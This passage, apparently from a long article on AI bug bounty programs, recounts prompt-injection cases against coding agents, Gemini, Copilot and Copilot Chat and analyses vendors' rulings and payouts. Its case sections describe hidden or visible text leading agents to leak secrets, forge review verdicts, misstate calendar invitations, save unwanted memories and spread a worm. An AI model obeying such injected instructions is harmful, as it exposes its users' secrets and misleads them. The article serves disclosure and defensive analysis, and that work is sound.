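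Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, would probably have rated the theft "important" under its own table, because it required the victim to do something. Microsoft's standard award for an important flaw in November 2026 was $2,500, five times what GitHub paid.

### Guan's objections

Guan told Lyons that the vendors should have warned users. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Some projects stay on one version of an agent until someone changes the setting, and Guan said he knew that some were using a vulnerable version. An advisory could have prompted them to update.

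The vendors could argue that an advisory normally points users to a repaired version, and an architectural limitation doesn't have one. This is a reasonable defense of GitHub's decision but a weaker defense of Anthropic's and Google's, because both released changes and could have named the versions that lacked them.

Guan also thought the changes were too narrow. Anthropic blocked the command he had used, but he argued that other commands could achieve the same result and that an agent should start with only the tools its job requires. A code reviewer, for example, may not need to run commands at all. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he made a similar point about Google, which had added instructions for Gemini without removing any of its tools. He had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix, so his claim that the attack still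 works against it is an inference from the design.

Making users responsible has some justification. By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from outsiders' copies of the project, and Guan acknowledges that only some projects have changed this setting. The volunteers behind the weather app would be exposed if they had turned that protection off. But they might have done so because they wanted the agent to review strangers' work, and until the vendor warned them, they could reasonably have assumed that a security review tool was safe for that.

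Attackers have since begun to try similar thefts. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text addressed to AI agents on GitHub, describes 43 attacks. In 19, the attacker tried to steal the agent's secrets. In another 16, the attacker tried to make the agent do a side job, such as promoting the attacker's own projects, and in the other 8, to forge the agent's verdict on what it was reading. In 24 of the 43 attacks, the text targeted a specific agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts incoming issues.

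The numbers are small and measure attempts, not successful thefts. They probably miss some attacks, because the study covered hidden text and Guan's attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents used visible text. Still, 19 of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to large technology companies, including Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's GitHub agent for Claude Code. So a vendor that calls prompt injection a known limitation may be leaving its own projects exposed too.

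### Hidden characters in Gemini

Google took no action when FireTail, a security company, reported that Gemini can read text that people cannot see. The text consists of special characters that most software doesn't display. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail describes putting some of these characters in the title of a calendar invitation. The victim's calendar showed the title "Meeting", but Gemini told the victim that the meeting was optional.

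FireTail's hidden text could also replace the meeting's description, its link and the name of its organizer. In one test, it changed the organizer's name to Barack Obama. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it was in the calendar. A stranger could use the hidden text to make an invitation seem to come from the victim's manager, with a link to a fake sign-in page.

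FireTail reported this on September 18, 2025, and received a "no action" response, according to Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person. Google ruled this way because the victim still had to believe the false details and act on them. FireTail presumably received no payment.

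Google has a point, since a stranger can already put a false name in an invitation using ordinary text, and no filter can prevent every lie. But a careful person can check ordinary text for signs of fraud. With FireTail's attack, she could read the invitation on her screen, find nothing wrong and then hear something different from Gemini, which she has reason to trust.

FireTail's stronger objection is that other companies had apparently solved the problem. In its tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. The flaw therefore differs from most prompt injection, which nobody can reliably fix. Some emoji flags use the same characters, so deleting them everywhere would have side effects, but Google could probably remove them from text before it reaches the model.

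Google's rules did not clearly support the refusal. Google's (2023) criteria for AI reports covered injections into tools whose answers are used for decisions that directly affect victims. Deciding whether to attend a meeting or follow its link is arguably such a decision. Google launched its new AI program less than three weeks after FireTail's report, and no category in it clearly covers such decisions. FireTail could perhaps have argued for context manipulation, worth up to $5,000, because the false invitation stays in the calendar and Gemini may read it again. But Google might not have regarded a calendar entry as part of Gemini's environment, as that category requires.

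### Hidden text in Copilot

Microsoft has treated some similar attacks on Copilot as vulnerabilities. In March 2026, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot received the identifier CVE-2026-26133. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), hidden instructions in files or emails could manipulate Copilot's summaries and lead users to take harmful actions. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1 (high), though it sounds very close to what Google had dismissed as social engineering.

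The score's components help explain the difference. The record lists an attack over the internet that is simple, needs no account and requires some action by the victim. It causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. With CVSS's values for these conditions, the two parts of the score are

ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

harm = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)] ≈ 4.22

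which add up to 7.05 before rounding up. If the attack had only altered the summary, with no loss of confidentiality, the harm would have been 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41, and the score would have been 4.3, or medium. Most of the severity therefore comes from the possibility that data leaks. The CVE doesn't show that Microsoft would treat a merely false summary as a vulnerability.

FireTail's calendar attack would probably have scored 4.3 on the same assumptions, because it changed what Gemini told the victim but did not by itself take any data. A medium score can be enough for a company to fix a flaw, but at Microsoft it usually isn't, because staff send only important and critical cases to engineers.

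According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Microsoft also assigned a CVE to a report by a researcher named Måløy, who found three ways for hidden instructions in outside emails to manipulate Copilot in Outlook. In June 2026 he had disclosed a related problem where a malicious web page made Copilot save an unwanted memory when the victim asked for a summary. The memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Under Google's table, an attack like this would count as context manipulation.

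Måløy later found a way to make an attack spread through Copilot for Word. He published a description before Microsoft had fully fixed the problem, but withheld the exact wording of his prompt. He argued that organizations could take precautions if they knew about the risk, and would be just as exposed if he kept quiet. Guan made much the same argument about the missing advisories. However, an organization that uses Word every day may have few precautions available short of turning Copilot off.

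### A file name in Copilot Chat

Tenable, another security company, found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, but it had trouble reporting the flaw. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the company asked GitHub for a contact on July 9, 2025. GitHub replied that it accepted vulnerability reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use.

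On August 6, Tenable noticed that GitHub had made Copilot Chat's code public. The security instructions published with the code directed researchers to Microsoft rather than GitHub's bounty program. Tenable sent its report to Microsoft, which opened a case the same day, four weeks after the first request.

Microsoft decided that the flaw was not a security issue because its code editor's Workspace Trust feature should protect users from it. The feature asks people who open a folder whether they trust its authors, and limits what the editor does until they agree. The decision made the user responsible, much as GitHub does when people give its AI tools untrusted content. Under its bounty rules, Microsoft normally pays nothing for a finding that is not a security issue. Tenable published the flaw along with Microsoft's explanation.

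The ruling makes sense for a folder downloaded from a stranger. Once the user trusts the folder, the editor may run code from it, so an attacker who controls the folder could plant a harmful program without needing a strange file name. Prompt injection adds little to what that attacker can already do.

It makes less sense when an attacker controls only the file names. Suppose a bakery's web developer keeps customers' photos in the same folder as the website's code, and a customer uploads a cake photo whose name contains an instruction. The developer trusts the folder because she wrote the code in it. Her editor would never run a photo as a program, but an assistant that reads the list of files might follow the instruction in the photo's name. Whether that does harm depends on what the assistant can do without asking her.

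## What the rules do to payouts and to researchers' effort

These rulings might lead researchers to stop reporting prompt injections and go back to ordinary web flaws. It is hard to tell how many have, because vendors publish what they have paid but rarely publish how many AI reports they received or rejected, or how those numbers changed when they rewrote their rules. The best evidence on how researchers respond to money comes from a study of Google's rewards for ordinary software flaws.

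### What vendors have paid

The table lists the main published totals. Only the Google rows are limited to AI flaws.

| Vendor and period | What the figures cover | Reports | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 to October 2024 | Generative AI flaws | Over 140 | Over $50,000 |
| Google, to October 2025 | All AI flaws so far | – | Over $430,000 |
| Google, April 2025 | AI event in Tokyo, by invitation | Over 70 | Over $400,000 |
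| Google, 2025 | All AI flaws | – | $890,000 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Zero Day Quest, on Copilot and cloud | Over 600 | Over $1.6 million |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Zero Day Quest, on AI and cloud | Nearly 700 | $2.3 million |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | All products | 2,531 eligible | Over $20 million |
| Anthropic, to May 2026 | All security flaws | – | $550,835 |
| Anthropic, the 90 days before that | All security flaws | 429 | $199,450 |

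Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, according to heise and TechRadar. That is almost 18 times the first year's total for AI flaws, but only about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid for flaws of all kinds in 2025. It paid more than $3.7 million for Chrome flaws alone, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*.

Google paid much of its AI bounty money at events that most researchers could not attend. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the Tokyo event as the company's first invitation-only hacking event devoted to AI. If Google counted all the Tokyo awards as AI payments, the event accounts for about 45% of the 2025 AI total. The share paid to invited researchers may be higher, because an October event in Mexico City covered AI along with Android and cloud products and paid $566,000 in all. Across all of Google's programs, the four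 invitation-only events of 2025 accounted for only about 17% of the money.

The Tokyo reports also earned far more, about $5,700 each on average, compared with about $360 for first-year reports. Part of the gap comes from which reports were counted. Heise describes the Tokyo reports as valid, while Google said only about one in six first-year reports led a product team to act, close to the rate across its other programs. If Google paid only for those, they averaged about $2,100 each. The rest of the gap could reflect the skill of the people Google invited, or the targets, since its events may feature unreleased products.

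Google's total payouts for AI flaws rose by about $380,000 in the second year, and the Tokyo event, with $400,000 in awards, could explain all of that increase. The figures do not match exactly, since the first year's $50,000 and the Tokyo awards add up to more than the $430,000 total that Kotsovinos and Flynn gave in October 2025. Google may have paid some of the Tokyo awards later or counted them elsewhere.

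The new AI program, with its price table, opened that same month. By the end of the year it had paid $350,000 according to TechRadar, or $390,000 according to heise. Either amount is large for less than three months, and might mean that clearer rules and higher maximum rewards brought in more reports. But the Mexico City event was held the month the program opened, and the published figures don't show whether the program's total includes the event's AI awards.

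Microsoft publishes no separate figure for AI bounty awards. Microsoft (2025) reported $17 million in awards to 344 researchers in the year to June 2025. The closest it came to an AI figure was the $1.6 million total for its hacking event, Zero Day Quest, which covers both Copilot and cloud services. Researchers can't tell from that total whether most of the money went to prompt injections or to ordinary cloud flaws.

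Microsoft has changed its awards for AI flaws more sharply than any other vendor. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it would keep its doubled Copilot awards to encourage AI research. A year later, the maximum for a critical AI flaw in the consumer Copilot had fallen from $30,000 to $8,000. If researchers choose targets by payout, Copilot reports should have dropped after the cut. Microsoft could check this from its own records, but it has published only company-wide totals.

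Microsoft has published one figure on the effect of scope. It awarded $800,000 under its wider scope, according to ITPro, or about 4% of the year's total. Microsoft would not have paid this money under the old rules, but the figure doesn't measure how much extra work the new rules caused, because some of the researchers might have found the same flaws anyway and reported them for nothing.

Anthropic's program is growing too. By May 2026, it had paid more than a third of its all-time total in the last 90 days, and most of those days fell before the program opened to the public. It paid an average of about $465 per report in that period, counting reports that earned nothing. It had rated fewer than 1% of reports critical, which could mean that Anthropic's products have few critical flaws, that its staff grade strictly, or that the scope rules remove many of the worst AI flaws before anyone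 rates them. The payout total also covers ordinary flaws, so it doesn't show how much researchers earn for AI flaws.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its general bug bounty program, which had barely changed since 2013. The largest reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for flaws in the least important products stayed the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. All six authors work at Google and used its internal records, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

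They counted 957 separate flaws from 487 researchers, leaving out duplicates and everything from grants and invited events. The table gives monthly averages for all flaws, for those Google rated high or critical, and for those with "high merit", Google's internal label for reports of exceptional quality.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
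|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, then 48.3 | $1,507, then $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, then 15.3 | $2,292, then $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5, then 4.7 | $5,064, then $13,017 | 1.34 |

Elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of flaws divided by the percentage rise in the average reward. For all flaws, the number rose by 37% and the reward by 177%, giving an elasticity of about 0.21. At that rate, doubling rewards would bring in about a fifth more flaws. For high-merit reports, the number rose by 211% and the reward by 157%, giving an elasticity of about 1.3, so these reports increased by a larger percentage than the reward did. This estimate is rough because the program received so few high-merit reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39.

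A rise after an increase in rewards may have another cause. To check, Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts afterward, then measured the gap between the lines in July. For all flaws, the gap was about 10 a month, but the data were also consistent with no gap. For flaws in Google's most important products, it was 2.3 a month, which is unlikely to be due to chance. When they excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose, although the most valuable kinds still did. The evidence is therefore fairly good that higher rewards brought in more of the best reports, but weak that they brought in more reports overall.

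The average reward can change even when prices don't, because it depends on the mix of reports. Suppose a program pays $1,000 for an ordinary flaw and $10,000 for an excellent one. If it receives nine ordinary flaws and one excellent one, the average is $1,900. If it receives eight and two the next month, the average rises 47% to $2,800 at the same prices. Something similar happened in the two Google programs that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Their reward tables had stayed about the same since 2022, but the average payment rose by 76%. The elasticity of 0.21 may therefore understate how strongly researchers respond to the posted prices.

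The additional valuable flaws came from researchers who had already taken part in the program and from a small group of unusually productive newcomers. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional researchers respond to higher rewards because they depend on the income. They think the majority, who come across a flaw while using a product or look for flaws as a hobby, need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile but hardly respond to anything beyond that.

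The study is relevant to AI flaws mainly because one of its comparison programs, Google's abuse program, handled AI reports at the time. That program's reports did not increase significantly when the general program raised its rewards, and very few researchers moved between the programs in either direction. Finding a flaw in a web server and getting an email assistant to leak an invoice take different skills, so higher AI rewards would probably attract few of Google's web specialists, though they might still attract good AI researchers from other companies' programs. The study excludes invited events, which probably accounted for nearly half of Google's AI payments in 2025, so it can't show how researchers respond to them.

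Which products a program covers may matter more than how much it pays. In 2025 Google added AI products to the abuse program's targets, and the number of high-merit reports in that program rose. Most of the additional reports concerned the new AI products. Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason the abuse program stopped being a useful comparison, but it is also some of the most direct evidence available on AI flaws. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to the rules, since people can't report flaws in a product before it exists.

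### Jailbreaks that earn nothing

Researchers don't work only on flaws that earn bounties. Jailbreaks of Google's models have been out of scope for its program since 2023, but Google wrote in 2024 that many researchers were interested in, and were finding, out-of-scope flaws, particularly jailbreaks.

Their persistence is consistent with Wang's study, in which money mattered little to most researchers. A student might jailbreak a chatbot for a thesis chapter or to have something to show her friends, whatever Google paid. Google's remark doesn't show that the rules have no effect, because more people might have worked on jailbreaks if Google had paid for them. Some of the researchers may also have hoped that Google would make an exception.

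Scope rules can still affect what researchers do with a jailbreak after they find it. Google makes advance notice a condition of any reward, and asks for it even when a finding earns none. A researcher who finds a way to steal an invoice loses up to $15,000, or more with a bonus, if she publishes before Google can fix it. If she publishes a jailbreak early, she loses no money, because Google would not have paid her for it. Excluding a class of flaws may therefore make early publication more likely without reducing the amount of research.

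There is less evidence on researchers' motives. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Akgul and colleagues in which bug hunters counted rewards among their most important motives, but that survey covered bug bounties in general. No published survey appears to have asked researchers who work on AI flaws why they avoid a program or publish a flaw instead of reporting it.

Individual cases are mixed. Tenable published its file name attack after Microsoft decided it was not a security issue, and Måløy published his Copilot worm so that organizations could protect themselves. A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse released working exploits publicly and accused Microsoft of mishandling reports and withholding payments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). All of them dealt with Microsoft, so their cases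 are not evidence about researchers who never contact a vendor.

Some researchers can also sell a flaw to exploit brokers, which buy attack methods. Brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programs, often orders of magnitude more, but Wang and colleagues note that they want only a narrow range of flaws.

### Reports written by machines

Comparisons of vendors' totals from 2025 or later also need to account for researchers' use of AI tools. Google said it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report had become three times as long. It attributed the change to AI agents that find vulnerabilities and write them up.

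Google gave the number of duplicates but not the total number of reports, so the share of duplicates is unknown. If 2 in every 100 reports were duplicates in 2023, and Google now receives 300 reports for every 100 it received then, 30 of those 300, or one in ten, would be duplicates.

Google generally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so the risk of duplicates lowers what researchers can expect to earn. Suppose a researcher expects to find a $5,000 flaw after 50 hours of work. With a 10% chance that someone else has already reported it, she earns $4,500 on average, or $90 an hour. If the chance rises to 60%, she earns $2,000, or $40 an hour. Google would have to raise the reward to $11,250 to restore her original pay. Even if a vendor keeps its rewards the same, its best researchers may therefore move to flaws that machines are less likely to find first.

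Google has tried to steer them in that direction with its new Android and Chrome rewards. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* lists several of the changes. Google stopped paying extra for some kinds of Chrome attack, asked for proof that certain Linux kernel flaws could be exploited on its devices, and offered more for reports that propose a patch. It also said that AI had made long, detailed write-ups easier to produce, and that its own tools could now explain flaws and suggest fixes. Google's AI program pays more for well-written reports, and these developments weaken one reason for doing so.

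Google paused part of its open source bug bounty program on October 1, 2026, because invalid reports had overwhelmed the engineers and volunteers who review them, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. In 2025 the program received 192 reports and rewarded 62 of them. Google removed the reward amounts for product flaws, directed researchers to its other programs, and promised an update in early 2027. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already closed his bounty after receiving dozens of reports that showed no real flaw.

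Reports to Microsoft rose sharply in the first half of 2026. The company's explanation, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Awards Record $20 Million to 562 Researchers*, is that more researchers were taking part and more of them were using AI tools. Average earnings per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $35,000. eSecurity Planet links the fall to AI tools, which make it easier for newcomers to submit simpler flaws.

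The average could have fallen without established researchers earning less. If the previous year's 344 researchers had all returned and again earned $17 million in total, the other 218 would have shared about $3 million, or $14,000 each, and the average would have fallen to the same level. Microsoft had also widened its scope during the year, which could have attracted newcomers regardless of AI.

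Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI tools became common the next year. When they extended their counts to September 2025, the number of flaws and the number of new researchers had risen further, but they could not tell whether this was a delayed response to the higher rewards or a result of better tools. Researchers found the most valuable flaws less often later in 2025, perhaps because they had already found the easier ones. The cause of the growth in Google's AI payments is also unclear, since the company launched new AI products, held invited events and raised its maximum AI reward in the same year that these tools spread.

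### What automatic disclosure could show

Outsiders currently see a vendor's decisions mainly when a researcher complains about one. Google plans to publish reports that earned large payouts in its general program, which could provide a better record. It expects the first to appear on its bug bounty site in early 2027. Google is letting researchers remain anonymous because many do not want their names next to a dollar amount, which suggests that the published reports will include the amounts.

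With both the reports and the payments, a researcher could compare the panel's decisions. Suppose Google paid $20,000 for a flaw that exposed customers' home addresses and $10,000 for a flaw in a similar product that exposed their calendars, and published both reports. Someone who found a way to read other people's contact lists could work out which case hers resembles and ask the panel to explain if it paid her much less. Readers could also estimate how Google judged a report's quality. If the table gives a base reward of $20,000 for a flaw and Google paid $10,000, the panel probably applied the 0.5 multiplier for a poor report.

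But the record will include only reports that earned at least $10,000. Decisions about whether a flaw counts, which cause most of the disputes over AI, will stay private unless the researcher publishes them. Google paid Guan $1,337 for the attack on its coding agent and took no action on FireTail's hidden characters, so neither report would have qualified even if the policy had applied to AI reports. A researcher who reads only the successful reports could conclude that Google pays for some kinds of leak without learning how many similar reports it rejected.

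If Google extended the policy to the AI program unchanged, its exemption for special events would keep some of the best-paid AI findings private, because they come from events like the one in Tokyo. Some published cases could also be hard to follow after researchers remove identifiers and other sensitive details.

Chrome's bounty program may provide comparable AI rulings sooner, because it already publishes every reported vulnerability after a delay and has reward categories for AI features. If the published records include payments, researchers could compare small awards with large ones, which the $10,000 threshold prevents elsewhere.

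Publication could change what researchers work on too. Google says it wants to help people and AI agents get better at finding flaws. A detailed account of a successful attack could lead a skilled researcher to a related flaw that nobody has considered. But it would also give automated tools an example to copy, and Google might receive many more reports of variations on flaws it has already fixed. Google hopes other companies will go further and publish all the reports they reward. If OpenAI and Microsoft did so, a researcher could check whether a prompt injection that earned $8,000 from one would have earned $30,000 from the other.
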